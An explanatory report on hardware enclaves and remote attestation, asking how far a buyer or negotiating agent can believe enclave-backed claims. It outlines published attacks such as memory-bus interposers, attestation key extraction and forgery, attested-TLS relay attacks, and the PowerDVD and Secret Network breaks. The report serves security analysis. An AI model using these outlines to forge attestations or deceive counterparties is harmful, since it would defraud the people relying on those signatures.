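# Attacks on trusted enclaves and how far to believe negotiation claims that rest on them

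## What an enclave proves, and how a negotiator can use it

A trusted enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected area of a computer. The rest of the machine should be unable to read or change the code and data inside it, and so should the host, meaning whoever runs the computer and controls its operating system, firmware and hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer). Intel and AMD build enclaves into their server processors. Cloud companies rent them to customers such as banks and genomics firms that want to process confidential data on hardware they do not own.

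The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that genuine hardware is running a program with a given fingerprint in the enclave. Anyone with an internet connection can check the signature. Attestations interest negotiators, and people who build software agents to negotiate for them, because one side of a negotiation usually knows things that the other wants to know but can't check. If both sides have read a program that can examine the private facts and report one agreed conclusion, an attestation supports that conclusion better than the speaker's word alone. A statement supported this way is an enclave-backed claim.

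Suppose a company for sale is worth $14m if its revenue is above a set level and $10m if not. The buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that revenue is above the level, so they value the company at 0.6 × $14m + 0.4 × $10m = $12.4m. The seller knows the answer but does not want to open the books to a possible competitor, so the two sides agree on a program that reads the books and outputs only whether revenue is above the level. The seller's agent runs the program in an enclave and presents the attestation. If the attested output is that revenue is above the level, a buyer who fully believes it will pay up to $14m. That is fair to a seller whose revenue really is above the level, but a seller whose revenue falls short could fake the attestation and collect up to $14m for a company worth $10m. How far the buyer should believe the attestation depends on how enclaves work and how people attack them.

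### Keeping the host out

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change everything a virtual machine holds. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these restrain employees without changing what the machine lets them do. An enclave enforces the restriction in the chip. Data is readable inside the processor package, but when it leaves for the memory chips, an engine in the memory controller encrypts it under a key that the hypervisor never holds. On AMD's processors, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a different key for each virtual machine.

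The engine mixes the physical address into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But it mixes in nothing that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (deterministic memory encryption). Anyone who can see the ciphertext can therefore tell when a value returns to an earlier one, and researchers have used this in practical attacks. AMD's current processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but only if the operator has switched the feature on.

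Encryption also doesn't stop a host from moving pages it can't read. Suppose the revenue program keeps a running total in memory. The host copies the encrypted page, waits for the program to subtract a large refund, and puts the old copy back. The page still decrypts, but to the total from before the refund. Preventing this requires freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. AMD's design provides freshness against a hostile hypervisor with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table on each access to private memory. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears a flag in the table, and the next access raises a fault that the virtual machine can catch.

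Three products matter in this report. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the oldest, protects a single program or part of one. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it without rewriting it. AMD's counterpart is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) dates it to 2020 and reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud use it. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. This report calls it an "enclave" too, except where the difference matters.

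### Measurement and attestation

The buyer gains nothing from a well-shielded program without knowing which program it is. So the hardware computes a measurement as the enclave starts: a cryptographic hash of the program and settings loaded into it. On SEV-SNP the Secure Processor does this page by page. For each page of initial memory it computes

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

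and the last value in the chain is the measurement. One changed byte gives a different result, and so do the same pages in a different order. The buyer can work out the expected value in advance from the agreed source code. For that, both sides must be able to build the program identically down to the byte, and a timestamp left in a compiled file is enough to spoil the match.

A measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial image. Files that the machine reads from disk after booting, or code that it fetches over the network, do not change the measurement. TDX has extra registers in which a running virtual machine can record hashes of what it loads later, but *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that SEV-SNP has no equivalent. The safe course for the buyer is to insist that the revenue program be part of the initial image. The measurement does not cover the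 books themselves, which are data.

The attestation (Intel calls it a quote, AMD a report) contains the measurement, the firmware versions, various settings, and 64 bytes that the program inside the enclave can set to anything. Those 64 bytes make the attestation usable in a negotiation. The buyer's agent sends a random number, called the challenge. The program writes a short document containing the challenge, its verdict on revenue and perhaps a hash of the books it read, then hashes the document and puts the result in the 64 bytes. The signature then covers the verdict as well as the program's identity. The program can commit to an encryption key in the same way, which assures the buyer that a connection ends inside the enclave and not at another of the seller's machines.

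On receiving the document and the attestation, the buyer's agent has five things to check:

1. The signature on the attestation is valid under the public key that came with it.
2. A chain of certificates leads from that key to the chip vendor's root key, and the vendor has revoked none of them. The agent should carry its own copy of the root key, since someone on the network could substitute a false one.
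3. The measurement equals the one the buyer computed, and the settings are acceptable. Debugging, for instance, must be off.
4. The machine has trusted status, which is the vendor's verdict that its firmware and settings are up to date.
5. The 64 bytes match the document, and the document contains the buyer's own challenge. Otherwise the seller could be reusing an attestation from a better year.

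Of the checks, trusted status leaves the verifier the most leeway. Intel's *Platform TCB* lists six possible values. "UpToDate" means the machine has the latest patches and no known security advisory applies, "OutOfDate" means patches are missing, and the others cover cases such as a fully patched machine whose settings still need changing. On AMD, the report lists firmware versions, and the verifier sets its own minimum. Operators need time to patch a large fleet after each fix, so Intel expects verifiers to tolerate out-of-date machines for a while, and one of its sample policies accepts any machine whose patch level is less than seven months old. That policy is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a cloud company, but a buyer who applied it to a seller with control of the machine could give the seller several weeks or months to exploit a published flaw.

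*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a vendor-neutral description by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system, partly on evidence of that quality. Even after a perfect score on the five checks, the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the system. AMD similarly describes attestation as a way to delegate the decision to the owner of the virtual machine, who then chooses whether to hand over secrets. The sale of the company does not fit that description very well, though. AMD's virtual-machine owner is a customer checking a hosting provider, and both want the program to run correctly. The buyer is checking a program that the other party to the deal has launched, possibly on that party's own hardware.

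### The keys behind the signature

The secret key that signs attestations is the attestation key, and the two vendors protect it quite differently.

Intel does the signing inside its own enclaves. A virtual machine under TDX requests a report on itself from the processor, and the report goes to the Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel supplies. According to Intel's guide to enabling TDX, the Quoting Enclave confirms that the report comes from the same machine and then signs it. The Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key itself, so an outsider can't trust the signature until something else certifies the key. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, does this. It derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from secrets in the processor and the current security version, and uses the PCK to sign a statement containing a hash of the public attestation key.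 Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and that certificate chains up to Intel's root.

A rogue enclave cannot get the PCK by requesting it, because the processor derives the key partly from the identity of the enclave's signer, so an enclave that Intel did not sign would receive a different key. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for a platform that computes on private data, adds that Intel keeps its own copy of the underlying secret. The buyer therefore relies on Intel to guard that copy and to release only well-behaved enclaves. In a company sale this reliance is probably reasonable, since Intel has no stake in the price.

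AMD's chain is shorter. The Secure Processor signs reports directly with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives by a one-way function from the firmware versions and secrets fused into the chip at manufacture. Each firmware update therefore gives the chip a new key, and someone who stole the old key should be unable to compute the new one, though AMD has not always been able to ensure this. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a root key for each product line signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each VCEK. Cloud companies that do not want to reveal which chip is running can use a variant, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, whose certificates omit the chip's identifier.

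| | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the chain | Intel's root certificate authority | AMD Root Key |
| Intermediate step | Intel's authority for PCK certificates | AMD SEV Key |
| Key specific to machine and firmware | Provisioning Certification Key | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key |
| Key that signs the attestation | Attestation key that the Quoting Enclave generates | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key |
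| Where the signing key is | Inside an SGX enclave | Inside the AMD Secure Processor |

The last row matters because an Intel machine's attestation key is stored inside an SGX enclave, so a technique that reads SGX enclaves in general may well read the key too. TDX also relies on SGX to sign its quotes, so a flaw in SGX can discredit a TDX machine's quotes even if TDX itself is sound. On AMD, an attacker who wants the VCEK has to get at the Secure Processor or the secrets from which it derives the key, because reading a virtual machine's memory is not enough.

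Intel's older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures. Each machine had its own secret key, but one public key verified signatures from the whole group, so a verifier learned that a genuine Intel machine had signed but not which one. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) gives user privacy as the motive. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, an attack on SGX, observed that if nobody can link a quote to its signer, a single compromised machine can erode trust in all the others. Intel says its Xeon Scalable processors have lacked EPID support since their third generation mainly because server customers wanted to run attestation with less dependence on Intel. Intel shut down the EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025. Under the certificate scheme that replaced it, a verifier can refuse one suspect machine and still accept the rest.

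### What a valid attestation leaves open

If all five checks pass and nobody has broken anything, the buyer knows that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware started the agreed program, and that this program produced the verdict in answer to the buyer's challenge. That is much better evidence than the seller's word, but it leaves several gaps.

An attestation may identify the individual chip, but it doesn't show the buyer where the machine is or who holds it. Rezabek and colleagues describe an operator who presents a valid attestation while running the workload on hardware in its own physical possession. A seller could therefore promise a well-known cloud company's data centre but use a server in its own office, and the attestation would look the same. Physical possession matters because neither vendor undertakes to stop someone who tampers with a running machine. According to Asad and colleagues,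 SEV-SNP's design treats the host as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes that the same host will not interfere with the hardware. That assumption may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it is much less clearly so for a seller with $4m at stake.

The buyer also doesn't know whether the program is sound. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe its behaviour, and the hardware will measure a program with a back door just as it would any other. The agreed program might count customers' deposits as revenue, or it might contain a bug that a carefully malformed spreadsheet can trigger. To rule out such problems, the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has to read the code before agreeing to it.

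In ordinary business, the most important gap is that the program reads whatever books the seller gives it. If the books are false, the verdict will be false too, even if the enclave is secure and the signature is genuine. To narrow this gap, the program could fetch account statements directly from the company's bank over an encrypted connection, so that the seller's machine relays the data but cannot alter it. Or the program can include a hash of the books in the signed document, as above. The buyer will receive the real books after the purchase, and if they do not match the hash, the buyer has good evidence that the seller showed the program something else. Because this check happens after the buyer has paid, its value depends on the buyer's chance of recovering damages.

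### Leaked secrets, altered execution and forged attestations

The gaps above exist even when the hardware works as designed. When it does not, it fails in one of three ways, which harm a negotiator very differently.

In the first, an attacker reads data that the enclave should have kept private. Most press reports of broken enclaves concern such leaks, and the usual customer, who might keep patient records on a rented server, uses an enclave mainly to prevent them. A leak hardly matters to the buyer of the company, because the secrets in the revenue program are the seller's books. If the seller hosts the machine and breaks into the enclave, it sees only its own data. A leak becomes serious for a counterparty when both sides put secrets in, for example when each gives the enclave its limit price and a program inside looks for a deal. Researchers have studied this design.

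In the second, the attacker alters the program's execution. The right program starts, with the right measurement, but the attacker then makes it compute the wrong thing, perhaps by restoring an old page of memory as in the refund example. The verdict is then false even though the attestation is authentic, and the buyer's checks cannot reveal the interference because the measurement dates from the start of the program. This technique would be useful to a dishonest seller, but it is laborious. The seller has to disturb a particular value in a particular program at the right moment, without crashing it, and work out a new method for the next program.

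In the third, the attestation is forged. The attacker has the attestation key, or another way to get a false statement signed, so the agreed program need not run at all. None of the five checks helps. The signature is valid because the forger made it with a real key, and the certificates are real because Intel or AMD issued them for that key. The forger copies the expected measurement from the same source code that the buyer used and fills in whatever firmware version the stolen key belongs to. The forger can also sign a fresh challenge whenever the buyer sends one. Van Bulck and colleagues did this against SGX in 2018, using keys they had extracted from Intel's Quoting Enclave. They convinced a remote party that a genuine enclave was running when the code was outside SGX and under their complete control.

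Their attack started with a leak and ended with a forgery, so the three forms are better for sorting what an attacker achieves than for sorting techniques. An attack that reads some enclave memory may or may not reach the attestation key, and a counterparty's safety depends almost entirely on whether it does. Someone who rents an enclave to guard a secret can often limit the harm from a leak by putting less into it. The buyer in the company sale can't do this, because the buyer's only protection is the signature, and the person best placed to forge it may be the one who profits from the lie. A forger can also reuse the key for any program and against any counterparty, until the vendor revokes it or verifiers stop accepting the firmware version it belongs to. A seller who holds such a key could make a $10m company appear to be worth $14m without supplying any books or running an enclave.

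## The view that attestation is sound when a trusted party hosts the machine

Intel, AMD and many companies that build on enclaves hold that an attestation is sound as long as a trustworthy party hosts the machine. They have had to defend this view since October 2025, when researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published the TEE.fail attack. It uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, to observe encrypted memory traffic. On Intel servers, it can recover the attestation key, which is enough to forge attestations.

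### Limits that the vendors had already stated

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that the research extends an earlier attack on servers with DDR4 memory to those with the newer DDR5, and that Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's bulletin of the same date, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. It refers to a table in AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP, which set out years earlier what the design covers.

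Asad and colleagues, who work at the company Confidential.ai, write that TEE.fail and similar attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. These attacks succeeded by doing what the design had assumed the host would prevent, so they did not show that the promised protection fails. The host's duty is also narrower than it may sound, because AMD treats as untrusted both the cloud company's administrators and any technician who can touch only machines that are switched off.

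The vendors had a commercial reason to set that limit. Intel's SGX for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write to memory, which made it resistant to this kind of attack. Intel has discontinued it, partly because of performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). The server version uses deterministic encryption, which handles the large memories that cloud customers want better. Those customers' machines were mostly behind locked doors, so Intel gave up a protection that they seemed not to need.

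Attacks that are out of scope do not have to stay that way, though. After researchers found a cheap way to make one memory location appear at two addresses, AMD added a startup check for such duplicates, and the attestation now includes the result. Asad and colleagues describe the exclusion of physical attacks as built into the architecture, but they also report this check, which narrows the exclusion slightly.

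BuilderNet, a system from the research organisation Flashbots, assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside enclaves that several operators run. Traders send it orders that an operator could exploit by trading first, so their position is much like that of a negotiator who puts a limit price into someone else's enclave. When the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated their attack on BuilderNet software, Flashbots replied that they had used a non-production copy in a lab, while real operators must run their machines in approved clouds, where they cannot install an interposer. BuilderNet also checks each operator's network address against a list, so a forged attestation is not enough to get in. Flashbots concluded that it needed no changes.

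The reply is convincing for BuilderNet, but attestation is only part of what protects the system. Flashbots also selects the operators and knows which addresses they use. A buyer dealing with a seller for the first time has no comparable list of known operators and addresses.

### A host with no stake in the deal

The vendors' view implies that neither the buyer nor the seller of the company should hold the machine. The seller could rent a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company, which would hold the server while the seller still supplied the books and started the program. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because the provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with a server. This is persuasive here, since a large cloud company would be risking its business for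 a share of $4m.

The arrangement also requires less of the third party than the traditional one, in which a competent and discreet accountant has to read the books and report to the buyer. The cloud company never sees the books and only has to not tamper with the server.

However, renting from a cloud company does not always put a neutral party in control of the software. Some customers rent a whole physical server ("bare metal") and install their own hypervisor. A seller who did this could not open the case but could run a hostile hypervisor. Researchers have used hostile hypervisors to forge SEV-SNP attestations, most recently with the software-only attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026). The buyer therefore wants to know who controls the hypervisor as well as who hosts the machine.

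An ordinary attestation does not prove that the machine is in a particular data centre or belongs to a named operator. The buyer needs location evidence, which proves one or the other.

### Building location evidence

Every server processor that supports enclaves has a permanent identifier. On Intel machines it appears in the certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key, and on AMD machines in the attestation report. If someone reliable publishes the identifiers of machines in secure places, the buyer's agent can check whether the seller's machine is among them.

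The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register that pairs chip identifiers with physical locations. Its members sign the entries and can add new ones but not change old ones. To register a machine, an operator has to satisfy the members about where it is. Sakurai lists several methods, including a visit by members to see the machine, radio tags that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs of what a website sent over an encrypted connection. The members then vote, and a majority admits the machine. A buyer who uses the register trusts that majority and the care of the inspectors, and trusts that nobody has moved the machine since. The register suits parties who would not agree on a single company to vouch for the machine, but registration is costly.

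The *Proof of Cloud* paper by Rezabek and colleagues describes a different scheme, despite the similar name. In Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the evidence comes from the cloud company's own equipment:

1. As the server starts, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records hashes of the software that loads. A TPM is a security component separate from the enclave, either a physical chip or a virtual one that the cloud company provides for each virtual machine.
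2. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM's main key, which identifies the TPM as one of its own. The TPM signs its record with a second key that depends on the main one.
3. The confidential virtual machine produces a TDX attestation that also vouches for the TPM's signing key.
4. The buyer's agent follows one chain of certificates to Intel and another to the cloud company. It then compares the hashes in the attestation with those in the TPM's record. The hash of the operating system's kernel, for example, should be in both.

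Without the link between the two, the seller could run the program on a server in the office, obtain a TPM record from a genuine cloud machine, and present the two together. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that DCEA prevents this even if the host's software is hostile. They built it on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. On bare metal, DCEA also records which hypervisor started, so the buyer would notice if the seller had installed a modified one. DCEA does not yet work on AMD because it needs extra registers that SEV-SNP lacks.

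The buyer now has to trust the cloud company and its TPMs as well as Intel, and TPMs have been attacked before. Sakurai points to TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on TPM keys that needed no physical access. Flashbots acknowledges that the TEE.fail paper also mentions forged TPM attestations from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A virtual TPM is only as safe as the hypervisor that provides it. If the link to the TPM breaks, the buyer has only an ordinary attestation and no evidence of location.

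Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor (September 2026), does not use the TPM. An organisation checks that Intel or AMD has signed the identifier of each machine it manages, then puts the identifier in a certificate, signs the certificate with its own key and publishes it. The buyer's agent makes the usual five checks, verifies the organisation's certificate, and compares its identifier with the one from the attestation. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a signed TPM record. The organisation certifies the chip's identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with firmware updates. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects a break-in, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the vendor.

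TEE Anchor should also catch a seller who has stolen the attestation key from a server in the office. The seller can sign anything with the key, but the vendor's certificate ties the key to the office chip, which no reputable cloud company has endorsed. For this to work, the buyer's agent must take the chip's identifier from the vendor's certificate, because the seller can write any identifier into the attestation.

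The chip vendors offer something similar. AMD can certify a signing key for a particular cloud company, and in 2026 Intel published Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs its identifier. Each works only on that vendor's chips, while TEE Anchor covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's forthcoming equivalent. Any organisation can issue the certificates, so an audit firm that both sides already use could run a few endorsed machines for company sales. But the seller can issue them too, and a certificate shows only that its issuer vouches for the machine, so the buyer needs a separate reason to trust the issuer. Sakurai's threat model leaves out hardware tampered with before delivery and intruders who reach the organisation's machines, so the buyer has to rely on the organisation to prevent both.

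### Checking one machine and talking to another

Location evidence describes the machine that signed the attestation. If the buyer's agent will exchange data with the enclave, it also has to know that its connection ends at that machine. Many systems try to ensure this with attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures ordinary websites. They usually send the attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

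Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led the work showing that attempts to bind an attestation to a connection can fail. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft first circulated in July, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of doing this. Four use a single value, such as the server's public key or a random number from the client, and three combine several values. The group modelled them in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found that with each of them a client could verify one machine and end up connected to another.

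One of the affected products is Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on their combined data without showing it to one another. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how the attack would work on their own system:

1. The client opens a connection and sends a random number. An attacker who controls the host intercepts the message and forwards it to the genuine enclave.
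2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts a hash of the public key and the random number into its attestation, and sends the attestation back.
3. The attacker, who has somehow obtained the temporary private key, completes the handshake with the client in the enclave's place.
4. The client finds a genuine attestation with the right program, the right random number and a matching key. It then sends its data to the attacker.

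The third step is the hard part, because the private key should never leave the enclave. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, states that the attacker must first extract the key, and lists physical access, transient-execution attacks and side channels as ways to do it. The last two let software infer secrets from traces that a computation leaves in the processor. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a news report on the work by SC Media, omits this condition. Sardar and colleagues add that the attacker might guess the key if the enclave generated it from poor random numbers. Some recent AMD processors had a fault in an instruction that supplies random numbers.

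The relay attack depends on an earlier leak, but it makes a small leak much more harmful. An attacker who can read one temporary key from an enclave, but not the attestation key, can still impersonate the enclave. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, describes a related problem, the diversion attack, in which the attacker steers the connection to a different machine that runs the same program with the same measurement, perhaps one that the attacker can open up.

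Sardar and colleagues told the first vendor in October 2025. Their September 2026 draft records these responses:

| Product | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March 2026 and two more, both critical, in August |
| Sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body | The maintainers archived it in July |
| Privasys, a set of enclave tools | Published advisories in September, then moved attestation to after the handshake |
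| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable, according to the draft |
| Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages | Still vulnerable, according to the draft |

The draft gives the relay flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than several attacks on the enclaves themselves, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison seems a little unfair, since a relay attacker has to extract a key first and might well use one of the lower-scoring attacks to do it. The critical flaws that Cocos AI disclosed in August are more alarming. In one of them, the client could accept an AMD attestation whose 64-byte field was empty, so nothing tied the attestation to the connection or to the client's random number. Privasys continued to have problems after a handshake redesign. In October, OffSeq's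 *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed another critical flaw in a Privasys product, along with fixed versions.

The companies concede the flaw but dispute its reach. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from Anjuna, which sells enclave software, attributes the flaw to one way of building the protocol, not to the hardware or to attestation itself. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that their design depended entirely on keeping one key secret, but point out that an attacker must both break into the enclave's memory and intercept the connection. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor removes most of the danger, because extracting the key should require physical access and an endorsed machine is kept where attackers can't reach it. That argument excludes bugs in the program and unknown flaws in the processor, so it is weaker against the software attacks in the NVD entry.

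Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. The two sides set up the encrypted connection, and the enclave then attests to a value that both ends derive from the connection's secret keys. A relay involves two connections with different keys, so the value the genuine enclave attests to does not match the one the client computes. The client must hold back anything sensitive until it has compared the two values, which is easy for a negotiating agent. For existing services, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which adds attestation for each connection without changing the application.

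The buyer of the company may be able to avoid the problem. If the attestation covers both the verdict and the buyer's own challenge, it does not matter how the document reaches the buyer. The relay attack matters when the buyer sends secrets to the enclave, such as the highest price they would pay, or when the buyer's agent believes a verdict only because it arrived over an attested connection.

### Bribery and legal compulsion

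The argument from reputation applies much less to a technician than to the cloud company that employs them. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe an interposer attack that needs one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker can do the rest through software. They name rogue technicians and contractors as possible culprits, as well as people who tamper with hardware before delivery. A seller with $4m to gain could offer a technician several years' salary. Location evidence would not reveal the scheme, because the machine would be where the certificate places it. The buyer depends on the cloud company's supervision of its staff, which the buyer usually cannot inspect.

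A court or government may also order the host to cooperate. The American Civil Liberties Union considered what would happen if someone coerced Meta into extracting a signing key from one of its Private Processing servers. Any computer with that key could pass off its own encryption key as an enclave's, and WhatsApp would send private messages to that computer. This risk is remote in the sale of an ordinary $10m company, but more serious if the company makes weapons, for example, and a government with authority over the host cares who buys it.

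The cloud company may itself have a stake, for instance if it is a rival bidder or the seller is one of its largest customers. The two sides could then run the agreed program with two unrelated hosts, preferably in different countries, and accept the verdict only if both attestations agree. A dishonest seller would have to corrupt both hosts.

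## The view that an enclave run by an interested party proves nothing

Sometimes the two sides can't agree on a neutral host, or the buyer can't reliably check that the seller used one. Some security researchers and many blockchain developers think an attestation from the seller's own machine is then worth no more than the seller's word, because whoever holds the machine can extract its key and sign anything.

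### The excluded attacker is the seller

Genkin and Garman said in their 2023 talk *SGX.Fail* that trust in an enclave depends entirely on the attestation key. The buyer can't tell where that key is, because attestations certify "what code is running but not where" (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, *Mind the Gap*, 2026). Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that this causes little trouble in ordinary cloud computing, where one company usually owns the hardware and manages the host, or several do under enforceable contracts. It matters much more when the seller manages the host.

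In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) did not accept the defence that TEE.fail needs physical access, writing that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". AMD had excluded such attacks years earlier, so the statement is wrong about AMD's documentation, but the buyer does need protection from the person holding the machine.

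Many blockchain networks were permissionless, meaning that anyone could join, and some relied on attestation to keep out machines that were not running the right program. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a thread on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, one participant objected that the 2025 interposer attacks changed nothing, because everyone already knew that physical access defeats SGX. Another replied that this was why open networks could no longer use it, and that the attacks bring back "full trust" even among banks and other known operators. The claim about known operators goes too far, since users still only have to trust a cloud company not to physically tamper with the server. But the objection to using SGX on open networks is hard to answer, and a buyer facing an unknown seller is in much the same position as such a network.

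The networks themselves seem to have agreed. A developer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, reviewed their responses in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Every network that published a response either already checked operators by some means beyond attestation or added such a check afterwards. These responses are better evidence than forum opinion because the networks had a commercial reason to stay open to any operator.

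An interested host can also mislead without breaking the enclave. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running software audits inside enclaves and warns that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. The seller could likewise run the revenue program on several drafts of the books and send the buyer only the best verdict. The buyer's challenge doesn't prevent this, because the seller can use the same challenge in every run.

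### What the SGX.fail study found

The sceptics' main evidence is the SGX.fail study (*SoK*), which is older than TEE.fail and involves no interposer. In it, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed the known attacks on SGX, measured how quickly fixes reached users, and broke two commercial systems.

Their survey lists 29 attacks or families of attacks. Enclave developers can block some of them, for example by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. But eight read data directly from the enclave or the processor. Only Intel can fix those, and they are the most likely to expose the attestation key. Two processor designs from 2021 were immune to five of the older leaks but had one that the earlier designs in the survey did not, ÆPIC Leak.

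Fixes were slow to arrive because SGX does not trust the operating system. Operating systems can load new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions in a processor, but under Intel's older EPID attestation this happened too late in startup to restore trusted status. The fix had to come in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, from the computer's or motherboard's manufacturer. The team collected all the BIOS updates they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median delay after public disclosure was 25 days for HP, 125 for Lenovo, and 52 for the median manufacturer. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix, and owners still had to install the update by hand.

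Intel waits before withdrawing trusted status from unpatched machines, so that honest customers have time to update. A dishonest seller can use that time to leave its machine unpatched and still have it trusted. If Intel withdrew the status at once, the buyer could reject the machine, and slow patching would matter much less. Genkin and Garman blame the delay partly on Intel's use of a single attestation service for everyone, when some customers need quick enforcement and others need months to update.

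ÆPIC Leak became public on August 9, 2022. Two months later, Intel still treated unpatched machines as trusted and planned to stop by March 7, 2023. According to the SGX.Fail website for the study *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the attack could extract an enclave's signing keys, and the attack's source code was public. A buyer who made all five checks in September 2022 could therefore have accepted a forgery from a seller who used the published attack.

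### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Studios encrypt these discs and do not want customers to have the keys, so PowerDVD kept the keys in an SGX enclave on the customer's computer. CyberLink's server required an attestation before sending them. Few home users would update their BIOS to watch a film, so the server also accepted attestations from out-of-date machines.

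The team used Foreshadow, an attack Intel had released a fix for in 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched processor of a 2015 design. They then ran CyberLink's key-download program outside SGX and used that key to sign an attestation that the program was running inside it. The server could not distinguish the attestation from a real one and sent genuine keys, which the team used to play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

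CyberLink, like the buyer of the company, had to decide whether to believe a signature from a machine that the other party owned. But its mistake was easy to avoid, because a buyer who insisted on trusted status would have rejected the old processor.

### Secret Network

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs contracts on encrypted data, had a market value of about $150m in early October 2022. Its validators, the computers that process its transactions, all held the same 32-byte master secret, called the consensus seed, in their enclaves. Anyone who extracted the seed could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. Operators had to put up about $35,100 to propose new blocks, but needed only a valid attestation to get a copy of the seed in their enclave. Genkin and Garman put the cost of registering at under $1, not counting the computer.

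Many in Secret's community thought that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the documentation required server hardware. The team bought a server with an affected processor, registered it and extracted the seed. To protect users, they decrypted only their own transactions. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which is the more worrying result for the buyer of a company. Unlike CyberLink, Secret tried to exclude machines with known flaws, but this server still had trusted status.

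| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 5, 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak tell Intel privately |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| October 1, 2022 | The SGX.fail team confirms that it affects Secret and tells the developers |
| October 4, 2022 | Secret stops registering new machines |
| November 2, 2022 | Secret readmits processor types that do not have the flaw |
| November 29, 2022 | Intel begins to withdraw trusted status from unpatched machines, earlier than planned |
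| January 2023 | Intel extends this to popular servers and desktops |

Secret later replaced the seed, but the new seed could not protect old transactions. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The operator of any of these machines could have kept an encrypted copy of the old seed and decrypted it later. SGX.Fail adds that the estimate omits attackers who took care to leave no trace on the blockchain.

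The design made the secret less secure as the network grew, since every new machine was another place to steal it from. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that correctness becomes more secure as the network grows, because a single honest operator can expose a false result by running the same program. That helps the buyer only if someone other than the seller controls one of the machines.

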